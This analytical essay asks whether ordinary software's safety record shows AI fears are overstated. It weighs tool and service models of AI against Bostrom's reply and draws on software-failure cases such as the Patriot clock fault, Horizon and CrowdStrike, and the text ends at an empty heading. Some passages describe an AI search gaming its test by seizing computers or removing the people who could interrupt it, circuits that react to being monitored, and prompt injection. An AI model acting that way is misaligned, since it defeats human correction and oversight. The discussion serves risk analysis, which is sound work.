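# Does the safety record of ordinary software show that fears about AI are overstated?

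## The argument from ordinary software and its premises

Fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from lost jobs to the loss of human control over machines more capable than people. A common reply to the gravest of these fears is an argument from precedent. Computer programs have run banks, aircraft, hospitals and telephone networks for decades. Some of them failed, and some of the failures killed people, but none caused a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger. People who make this argument conclude that because AI is software too, fears of an AI catastrophe are overstated.

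Most people hear a short version of the argument: a program does what somebody told it to do, somebody fixes it if it goes wrong, and somebody shuts it down if the fix fails. This version has force because it relies on things that have happened, while many of the fears rest on reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet. But it skips several steps, which are easier to see in more careful written versions.

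Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the argument in order to answer it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns machines that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and its tenth chapter considers the suggestion that engineers build such a machine as a tool rather than an agent. An agent, in this debate, is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Bostrom traces the suggestion to the observation that people use ordinary software for countless purposes without safety worries remotely like the ones in his book. On this view, engineers could build something of the same kind as a flight-control system or a virtual assistant, only more flexible and more capable. It would have no will of its own and would be software that "simply does what it is programmed to do".

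### The case for tools, services and normal technology

Two years earlier, Holden Karnofsky had defended the idea in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to design safe superintelligent agents. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute to donors. His objection about tools, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and search again. Nothing in the program aims to get the driver to take the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

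Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after a calculation. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data D. The tool then reports A to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries A out. Programmers can stop at the report whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky held that they can do this with most or all modern software. Even Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each. On this view, the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

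He endorsed the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure of it, and he did not infer from the history of software that AI was harmless. He drew from that history a recommendation about how to build AI. In a reply in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute granted that it had not answered the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

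*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) extends the argument from single tools to a whole economy of them. Eric Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. His main example is a translation service, which might surpass every human translator and still do nothing except translate. Some services would develop others, so the collection could in time do nearly everything people want done without any single machine pursuing its own goal across all of it. Agents are one product among others in his model. Drexler thinks the model fits existing practice in software engineering, which connects it to the safety record of ordinary software. He also thinks it brings "ample risks", including services that strengthen bad actors or addict their users. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his work raises a similar worry, that AI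 will be better at maximising something countable, such as clicks on a site, than at giving the site's users anything of value.

The fullest recent version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology may still transform society. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its future and to recommend how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Much of the prediction depends on AI spreading slowly. New methods may arrive quickly, but somebody has to turn them into products, and then firms, laws and habits have to change around the products, which took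 decades with electricity. Where errors could do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting how they will behave, and found that most still used simple statistical techniques several decades old.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that the software company Epic trained to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the training data in effect included the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to explain why people adopt complex models slowly where mistakes matter. But it is also a case where a good record under one set of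 conditions was a very poor guide to performance under another.

Their version relies less on the nature of code than Karnofsky's does. They attribute much of the safety to the institutions around a technology, and they present the whole picture as their median expectation rather than a certainty.

### Written programs and trained ones

Ordinary software follows explicit instructions that people wrote. To write a payroll system, a programmer must understand payroll well enough to break it into exact steps: multiply the hours by the rate, look up the tax band, subtract the tax, print the payslip. Programmers also use a lot of library code that they never study, but whoever wrote it understood that part of the task. Ideally there is also a specification, a written statement of what the system must do, which testers can check the program against. If a payslip is wrong, a programmer can usually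 trace the error to particular lines and change them.

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically from data. A junk email filter, for example, might add points to a message's score for the word "prize", subtract points for a sender the recipient knows, and discard any message that scores too high. A programmer could choose these weights by hand, but in training the computer sets them. It scores thousands of messages that people have already sorted, compares its results with theirs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process. More advanced filters also learn which features of a message to count. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, machine learning lets programmers supply examples instead of devising the logic for each new task. As a result, nobody has written the logic down.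 In a colloquium text published by the University of Oxford (2026), a speaker remarked that people now reverse the usual order by building a system, observing what it can do, and only then looking for an explanation. Many products contain both kinds of program. Social media recommender systems, for example, use trained models alongside roughly a million lines of hand-written code.

### Four premises, two conclusions

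With that distinction in hand, the argument from precedent comes apart into four premises.

1. *Record.* Ordinary software has run much of modern life for decades without a catastrophe.
2. *Cause.* The methods by which people build and check software, such as specification, review, testing and repair, made it safe.
3. *Likeness.* AI shares the features that made those methods work.
4. *Scope.* People will use AI in conditions that the record covers, with comparable inputs, tasks and surroundings.

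The cause premise is easy to overlook, and Bostrom explains the record differently. He observes that ordinary software very often fails to do "what it is programmed to do," if that means behaving as the programmers intended. On his account, the failures have stayed manageable because the software was not capable of very much. A program too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one however badly it is written, so its record is no evidence that a stronger program would be safe.

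The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives Bostrom some support. It reports that developers of dependable systems review, document and test far more than commercial developers but use the same underlying methods, and that those methods cannot dependably deliver complex applications. A defender of the precedent can reply that reviewing and testing *are* the method, and that the software people most depend on got a great deal of both. That seems right, but it makes the cause premise a claim about effort, which gives no assurance about an AI product that gets less of it.

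The claim that AI is software is much weaker than the likeness premise, though the two sound similar. A trained model does run on a computer as a mathematically exact procedure, but the likeness premise requires it to share the features that made earlier software safe. Judging that premise therefore requires first taking a view on what those features were. If software was safe because people could check written rules against a specification, a trained model has few written rules to check. If it was safe because hospitals and regulators refused to rely on anything unproven, the likeness can hold however the model was produced, provided that the same institutions treat AI in the same way.

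The argument needs a separate premise about scope. For example, the same Google Maps route planner could display a route to a driver or steer a car along it. Years of good routes on a screen are evidence of how well the program plans, but very little evidence of what happens when no one checks the plan before the car moves.

People who use the argument draw two conclusions from it, often without distinguishing them. The strong conclusion is that AI needs no special concern, while the weak one is that engineers and governments should start with ordinary engineering practices and demand evidence before departing from them.

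The strong conclusion requires all four premises to be nearly certain. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any premise is false, the precedent is no longer evidence against a catastrophe, though that doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Still, a one-in-three chance that the precedent offers no reassurance is too high to justify having no special concern about harm on that scale. The weak conclusion establishes only who has to produce evidence. It can stand even if a premise is doubtful, because good grounds for doubting a premise are the kind of evidence required.

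The strong conclusion appears mostly in the short form of the argument. Karnofsky and Drexler stop at the weak conclusion, since one warns against letting computers act too soon and the other lists risks at length. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the strong one when they say that control requires nothing drastic, but they also say that governments must regulate highly consequential uses of AI.

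### The circuit that became a radio

Bostrom's main reply considers what happens as programmers leave more of the thinking to the computer. Ordinary code requires somebody who knows how to solve the problem. When nobody does, a programmer can write a formal test of success and have the computer search for anything that passes it. Rudimentary software of this kind was already widely used when Bostrom wrote, and he granted that it posed no threat to humanity. He expected trouble from search that is both powerful and general, because it could find unwanted plans as well as good ones that nobody had thought of.

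His best illustration is a small experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. The computer tried many arrangements of a circuit on a reconfigurable board, scored the output of each, kept and varied the best ones, and repeated the process. Engineers consider a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, almost indispensable in an oscillator. The algorithm had no capacitors available but still found a circuit that produced the required output. When the researchers examined this circuit, they at first concluded that it "should not work". According to Bostrom, it had become a crude radio receiver. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from personal computers nearby in the laboratory, and the circuit amplified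 those signals into the output that the test required.

There was no programming error. The test measured the output without specifying where the oscillation should come from, so a signal picked up from outside scored as well as one the circuit generated itself. Nobody thought of the computers across the room as part of the apparatus, but the circuits were tested in that room and could use the computers' signals. Bostrom also mentions evolved circuits that responded to whether someone was monitoring the board with an oscilloscope.

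The radio example supports only part of Bostrom's conclusion. A search met the literal terms of a test in a way its designers had not imagined, but no harm followed, and a circuit cannot plan. His conclusion also requires that a much stronger search, with a rich model of the world, might pass its test by acquiring more computers or removing the people who could interrupt it. Bostrom acknowledged that the searches of his day were too weak to find such a plan, but that limitation of machines in 2014 is no reassurance about later ones.

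### Tools that wait

The defenders of tools reply that a route planner searches too, and nobody fears it, because it waits for a request, works on data that people have given it, stops once it has displayed a result, and leaves the action to a person. In Bostrom's worst cases, the machine usually acts without being asked, either during the search or after it. A program that does nothing by default, and can do only a few things on request, has no opportunity to act that way.

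In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Dan Bruiger (2021) argues that a machine with a task will not protect itself in order to finish the task unless somebody also instructs it to let nothing stand in the way. People could order Deep Blue, the chess computer, to take over the internet so that it could play better chess, and the result might be a catastrophe, but "it would be an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's". Bruiger concedes that this reasoning assumes people know what the program is. The "tricky part", he says, comes when they do not, as with a neural network, the kind of trained model behind most current AI.

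Drexler's version of the argument does not depend on reading the program. He holds that people can control an opaque algorithm by restricting the information and resources that cross the system's boundaries. The evolved radio supports him in part, since the circuit would have had no signal to pick up in a shielded box. But the experimenters did not know the boundary was open until they had puzzled over the result. Limits hold against a strong search only if they block every route it might find, so the people who set them have to think of all those routes.

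Leaving the action to a person also protects less as the advice becomes harder for that person to understand. A commenter on Karnofsky's Objection 2 illustrated this with a joke program whose aim is "peace on earth." It works out the best action and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, only sunshine and crickets are left. Karnofsky's tool reports the likely consequences of its advice, so a complete report would reveal this outcome. But a user would find it hard to check a plan they could never have devised, whereas a driver can compare a Google Maps route with the road.

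People may not keep to tools, since they have an incentive to build systems that act on their own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, and that no human controller has time to approve a swerve. The car needs autonomy, and autonomy reduces human control. Karnofsky had considered one such pressure, a race for power between rival developers, and replied that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is sensible, but it makes the argument much less reassuring, because safety then depends on restraint, and the history of route planners doesn't show that people will exercise it.

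Waiting for instructions and acting within narrow limits are separate properties, though people in the debate often treat them as one. A driverless taxi acts without waiting but only drives, while a general chat assistant waits for each request but can be asked for almost anything. Google Maps has both properties. An autopilot is ordinary software, yet it acts without asking permission for each movement, so waiting alone cannot explain ordinary software's good safety record, and narrow limits must explain a good part of it. The defenders' answer looks sound for a system with both properties. It is much less secure for a tool versatile enough to replace agents, because Bostrom expects such a tool to need powerful internal planning, which could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. Drexler himself says that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study.

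Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled his earlier guess that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that this distinction was probably one of them. After learning more about the field, he concluded that no academic discipline could claim the relevant expertise. His change of mind was about how much the experts' lack of concern counted as evidence, so the argument about tools still has to be judged on its merits.

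### Cases that test the premises

The harm that ordinary software has already done is the plainest test of the record premise. Flight-control software has one of the cleanest records, so it is a good case for asking how much a clean record can prove and which methods produced it. Two earlier disputes, over software for American missile defence and over the Y2K date fault, help in examining what causes a clean record, because repair, restraint or luck may explain why a feared disaster never happened.

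Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, and Ariane 5, a rocket, test the premise about scope, because in both cases engineers moved trusted code into new conditions. Driverless taxis test the premise about likeness, because they raise the question of whether a trained model can build its own safety record within set limits. OpenAI's faulty update to its GPT-4o model and prompt injection, the trick of planting instructions in text that a model will process, also test likeness, but they concern repair. The July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tests scope and the related claim that narrow limits keep a powerful search harmless.

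## The harm that ordinary software has done

Checking whether ordinary software has a good safety record requires some idea of how many people it has killed, and very few researchers have tried to find out. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made an early attempt, first published in 1994 and included in his book *Knowing Machines*. He looked for every accidental computer-related death worldwide up to the end of 1992.

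MacKenzie took his cases from *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures. He read every issue and, where he could, checked the reports against official inquiries or independent investigations. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including industrial robots and pacemakers. The computer had to be an important cause of the death, but not necessarily the only one. He left out deaths caused by military computers working as intended, as well as civilian bystanders, for whom he could get no reliable figures. Martin, who reviewed the book, thought these criteria were narrow, partly because they excluded computers used in weapons.

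### About 1,100 deaths, 30 of them from software errors

MacKenzie estimated about 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition of "computer-related" would remove many of the cases, though he thought only a bizarre one could bring the total much below 100. But the newsletter relied mostly on the English-language press and probably missed many single deaths in factories, so a complete count might be nearly double his estimate. Even 2,000 deaths worldwide would be fewer than half the 4,274 people who died on British roads in 1992 alone.

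He attributed only 30 of the deaths, under 3%, to errors in software. Two were patients who received overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. The other 28 were American soldiers killed by an Iraqi Scud missile in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, after the Patriot missile battery there did not try to intercept it.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24, so each converted time was about 0.0001% too small. An upgrade made the conversion more accurate, but its programmers missed one place that still used the old conversion. Two parts of the tracking calculation therefore used slightly different times, and the difference grew for as long as the system ran. After 100 hours it would have been about a third of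 a second, enough for the radar to lose a target as fast as a Scud. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The army knew about the fault, but officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long without restarting it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the corrected software arrived a day after the attack.

A further 48 deaths had physical causes, mostly stray radio signals that disturbed a computer. Nearly all the rest, 988 plus an uncertain number in the "tens", came from failures in how people and computers worked together. The uncertain number refers to cancer patients at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary. Staff had always adjusted the dose by hand to allow for the distance between the radiation source and the patient's skin. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that already made this adjustment, but nobody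 realized, and staff kept making it by hand as well. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before a new system revealed the mistake in 1991.

That program had no coding fault, and a tester who checked it against its specification would presumably have passed it. This seems to be typical. The National Academies attribute only a tiny proportion of software failures to bugs, in the sense of code that does not meet its specification. By far the largest class comes from mistakes in working out what the system needs to do, and the second largest from designs that people find hard to use. MacKenzie's low figure for software errors is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since it suggests that people died even though programmers had usually written what they meant to write.

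### Later counts

There seems to be no worldwide total more recent than MacKenzie's. In *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021) gathered 73 fatal cases from 1978 to 2014, largely from the same newsletter, but warn against treating the collection as a census. A table of major failures in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, over eleven times as many as MacKenzie attributed to software error up to 1992.

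The same table shows how much such figures depend on judgement. It gives six deaths for the Therac-25, where MacKenzie counted two, and 20 to 30 for the 1992 collapse of the London ambulance service's dispatch system. MacKenzie excluded the London case because the coroners seemed to think that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients.

Press reports give a rough idea of how often software does serious harm. Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014), in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, collected 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch", grouped them into stories, and read a large sample. Most of the stories described frustration or a delay of a few hours. But about once a month the news reported at least one death, injury or threat to somebody's food or shelter, and such reports were becoming more common. *FAIL* (2024), which used language models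 to analyse news of software failures, also found that the consequences became more severe between 2010 and 2022. Newspapers choose what to print, so neither trend proves that software became more dangerous. Software also spread into far more of life over the same years, and nobody has the usage figures needed to turn these reports into a rate.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Most of the harm linked to Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, would not appear in a count of accidental deaths. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches where no money was missing. The Post Office believed the system and held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. *Software is infrastructure* reports more than 900 false accusations of fraud. According to the Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), some people were held responsible for small sums,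 while others went to prison. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports the inquiry's findings that at least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves and at least 59 more considered it.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, traced the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon" (*Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*). He also found that some senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs in the system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025).

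Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and that the software gets 9,999 balances in 10,000 right. It will still produce about one false result a week, or about 50 a year. If few sub-postmasters steal, a large share of the shortfalls will be false. An investigator who assumes that the software must be right about a particular branch because it is almost always right will accuse innocent people year after year. The mistake is to judge the case by the software's overall record, even though the case was selected because something looked wrong.

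Horizon had limited abilities and no goals of its own. It did harm on this scale because an institution with the power to ruin people treated its output as fact. This is some evidence that weak software can do serious harm, although the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

### CrowdStrike and the 21st field

The Horizon errors built up slowly, branch by branch, but on 19 July 2024 a single faulty file stopped computers around the world almost at once. The file was an update to Falcon, a program companies use to monitor their Windows computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

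CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. CrowdStrike, the firm that makes Falcon, sends out new code in full releases, which it tests at length. Between releases it sends small files of rules describing suspicious patterns, which it treats as data rather than code. In February 2024 a release added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the first real ones all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.

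One of the rules the firm sent out on 19 July required specific content in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, ran past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had passed the rule because it was also built for a list of 21 values. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that more than 8 million Windows systems went into a loop of crashing and restarting.

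CrowdStrike had run manual tests, a fixed set of 12 automated cases and a stress test, and had then used several rules of the new type in production without trouble. But none of these tests or earlier rules involved a specific value in the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the software would handle one safely.

MacKenzie had warned three decades earlier that identical copies of a program give little protection against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. This makes it hard to argue from long experience that software is safe. A single untested input can stop millions of computers that have run the same program for years, so their record can't be counted as millions of separate successes.

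Recovery was quick. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99%, roughly the normal level, by 29 July. The company added the missing checks and now releases such files to a small group of machines first. People could repair the damage because the fault was simple, engineers could find the exact line of code that had failed, and the crashed machines did nothing further while they looked.

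### Near misses and the people who stop them

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles when there were none. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false. This is one of the few cases in which a computer's mistake could plausibly have led to catastrophe. It is hard to say how close it came to causing nuclear war, since other people would have had to believe the alarm and then decide to retaliate.

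The incident is consistent with the record premise, since no catastrophe followed. It gives much less support to the cause premise, that software has been safe because of specification, testing and repair. Those methods had failed to prevent the false alarm, and a man who distrusted the system caught it.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, who were fighting off small boats, believed it was descending towards them. The large display did not show changes in altitude as they happened. A less computerized ship nearby, the *Sides*, identified the airliner correctly. MacKenzie reports Gene Rochlin's explanation that crews on older ships gain understanding by constantly putting the data together themselves, and that people lose some of this understanding when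 a computer does it for them. If Rochlin is right, automation can weaken the human check that people rely on when automation fails.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Software's frequent failures are the more informative part of its safety record, because they show what happens when software goes wrong. Each was a small test of whether a software failure spreads beyond control. If Ko and colleagues' rate of one serious report a month held throughout their period, there were nearly 400 reports, and none of those failures grew into a catastrophe.

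The record is weaker evidence about the very largest accidents. Three air disasters account for 816 of MacKenzie's roughly 1,100 deaths, and when a few events dominate a total, the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. The period is also short, since MacKenzie found no well-documented death before 1978. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, fifty years without a given kind of accident can rule out only a yearly risk above about 6%. MacKenzie also doubted that the past was a good guide, because computers were becoming more common, more complex and more critical to safety.

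MacKenzie was also puzzled that the number of deaths was so low. He cites a challenge from the computer scientist David Benson, who asked for an example of a real-time system that worked adequately the first time people other than its developers used it for anything but testing. Benson received only one suggestion, which was controversial. Software usually works well only after it has failed repeatedly in use. MacKenzie argued that engineers had expected computers to fail and had designed around those failures. They hesitated to put a computer in charge of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added mechanical interlocks and backup systems. He called this a "self-negating prophecy" because the belief that computers were dangerous had made them fairly safe.

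If MacKenzie is right, fear helped produce the safety record. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the record as a reason to relax, because people who relaxed would be giving up one of its causes.

### Choosing precedents after the fact

The choice of precedents can also mislead. In a public debate on AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled that people had once feared writing, the printing press and trains. All three turned out well enough to remain in use, and their critics now look foolish. Airships never appear on such lists, because the people who warned against them as mass transport were right. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that made it through a selection, so such lists cannot show how often critics of new technologies are wrong.

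The argument from ordinary software is less exposed to this objection than the longer lists are, because "software" is a broad category that includes its own failures, and MacKenzie started from deaths rather than successes. Yet a milder form of the bias remains. The programs that now run banks and telephone networks are the ones that people kept and repaired, while many worse ones disappeared after a bad start. Their present reliability reflects years of correction. The better comparison for a new kind of system would be the record of programs in their first years of use, which Benson's challenge suggests is much worse.

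A more radical objection is that nobody can look back and find that humanity has died out. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people who use history to estimate the risk of extinction will therefore underestimate it.

A short calculation illustrates their point. Let P be the chance that some disaster happens during a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. People will be around to look back if the disaster never happened, which has probability 1 − P, or if it happened and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. The chance that those people find the disaster in their past is therefore PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%, so the disaster looks far less likely in hindsight than it was. If nobody could survive the disaster, no observer would ever find it in their past, however likely it was.

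Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is not a bias like survivorship. One way to see why is to treat the existence of observers as evidence too. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and one puts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone at 1% while the other puts it at 50%. Both predict that any observers will find a clean past, so finding one doesn't by itself favor either theory. But the first theory gave a 99% chance that there would be any observers, and the second gave only 50%. Someone who takes this into account should raise their confidence in the safer theory from 50% to about 66%.

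Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, though philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. The dispute makes little difference to ordinary software, because a catastrophe, as the record premise uses the word, need not kill everyone. If a software failure had destroyed a country's banking system or food supply, many people would have survived to write about it, and there are no such accounts. Observer selection matters mainly for events like a nuclear war after a false alarm, and even that might leave many survivors.

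### How far the record premise stands

Taken literally, the record premise is true, because ordinary software has done serious harm but has not caused a catastrophe. The looser claim that software has been safe is much harder to defend, especially given the harm to sub-postmasters. Nor have people recovered every time. CrowdStrike's customers were mostly running again within days, and society carried on after Horizon, but many of Horizon's victims could not. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a significant percentage of the postmasters who died after the inquiry began had not received full redress.

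In the recoveries in Dhahran, in North Staffordshire and at CrowdStrike, the fault did not change in response to the people looking for it. When a fault went uncorrected for years, it was because people had not noticed it or, at the Post Office, would not admit it. The record is good evidence that societies can survive passive faults like these, but it contains almost no cases of software that could work around an attempt to correct it.

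## Flight-control software and what a clean record can prove

Passenger aircraft are the best example for the argument from precedent. A fault in flight-control software can kill hundreds of people within minutes, yet when the computer scientist John Rushby reviewed the field in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), investigators had never attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby also credits software with the largest recent gain in air safety. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, and a warning system that depends on software has largely ended these accidents.

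Rushby wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which make the safety record of flight-control software harder to judge. Even so, if careful methods have made any software safe, they have probably made flight-control software safe.

### How airborne software wins approval

Makers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a document that industry and regulators wrote together and issued in 2012. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes it as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, but not the only way.

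Engineers start with the whole aircraft. They list the ways each function could fail, including by doing something nobody asked for, and sort the failures by severity. They then assign each piece of software a level based on the worst failure it could lead to. Rushby gives a target rate for each of the more serious kinds of failure. He also gives the number of objectives developers had to meet at each level under DO-178B, the previous edition, on which DO-178C builds.

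| Level | Worst result of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too strained to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | none given | 28 |

"Catastrophic" here means the loss of an aircraft, which is far short of a catastrophe for a society. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the following calculation. Suppose an airliner type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. To expect none of them in the life of the type, engineers must make each one rarer than once in a billion hours.

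Next, engineers write requirements for the software and break them down until a programmer can turn them into code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented, or code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody wanted.

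Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. At level A they use a measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under the definition in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994), testers must run the program to show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Suppose the braking panels on top of a wing may rise only if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or the pilot has pulled a lever. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC.

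| Test | On the ground | Wheels spinning | Lever pulled | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and their outcomes differ, which shows that this condition matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the lever. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the panels would need both spinning wheels and the lever. A tester who tried only the case where every condition is met and the case where none is would get the right answer both times and miss the mistake, which tests 1 and 4 would expose.

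Rushby points out that MC/DC also checks the requirements. If tests written from the requirements don't exercise some of the code, either the requirements are too vague or the code does something they don't explain. But Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey in which many developers called the method difficult and its cost exorbitant.

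People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. The FAA also approves some of the manufacturers' own engineers and relies on them for much of the oversight. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but these engineers may know a system far better than an outsider would.

The FAA approves complete aircraft or engines, never a program by itself, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions. In 2009, as a Boeing 747 was taking off from Johannesburg, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats to retract. Slats are surfaces on the front of the wing that provide the extra lift a plane needs at low speed, including during takeoff.

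### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Nothing in this process measures how often the software fails. It would be difficult to measure this by flying the aircraft for a long time and counting the failures, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that each flight hour carries the same small chance p of failure, whatever happened in earlier hours. The chance of n clean hours in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A reasonable upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because a system with a higher p would produce such a long clean run less than one time in 20. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

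To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340,000 years to log that many hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century, and strictly speaking its operators could not change the software during that time.

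In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the expected wait for one failure was 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

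One approach was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the resulting drop in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

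The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

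Butler and Finelli warned that, without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". This had not happened in passenger aviation by the time of Rushby's review, some 18 years later. People who cite software's safety record as a reassuring precedent for AI can fairly count this as an expert warning that did not come true in that field. But Butler and Finelli's mathematics still holds, because it showed that testing could not prove such software safe in advance, not that the software was unsafe.

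### What a clean run promises

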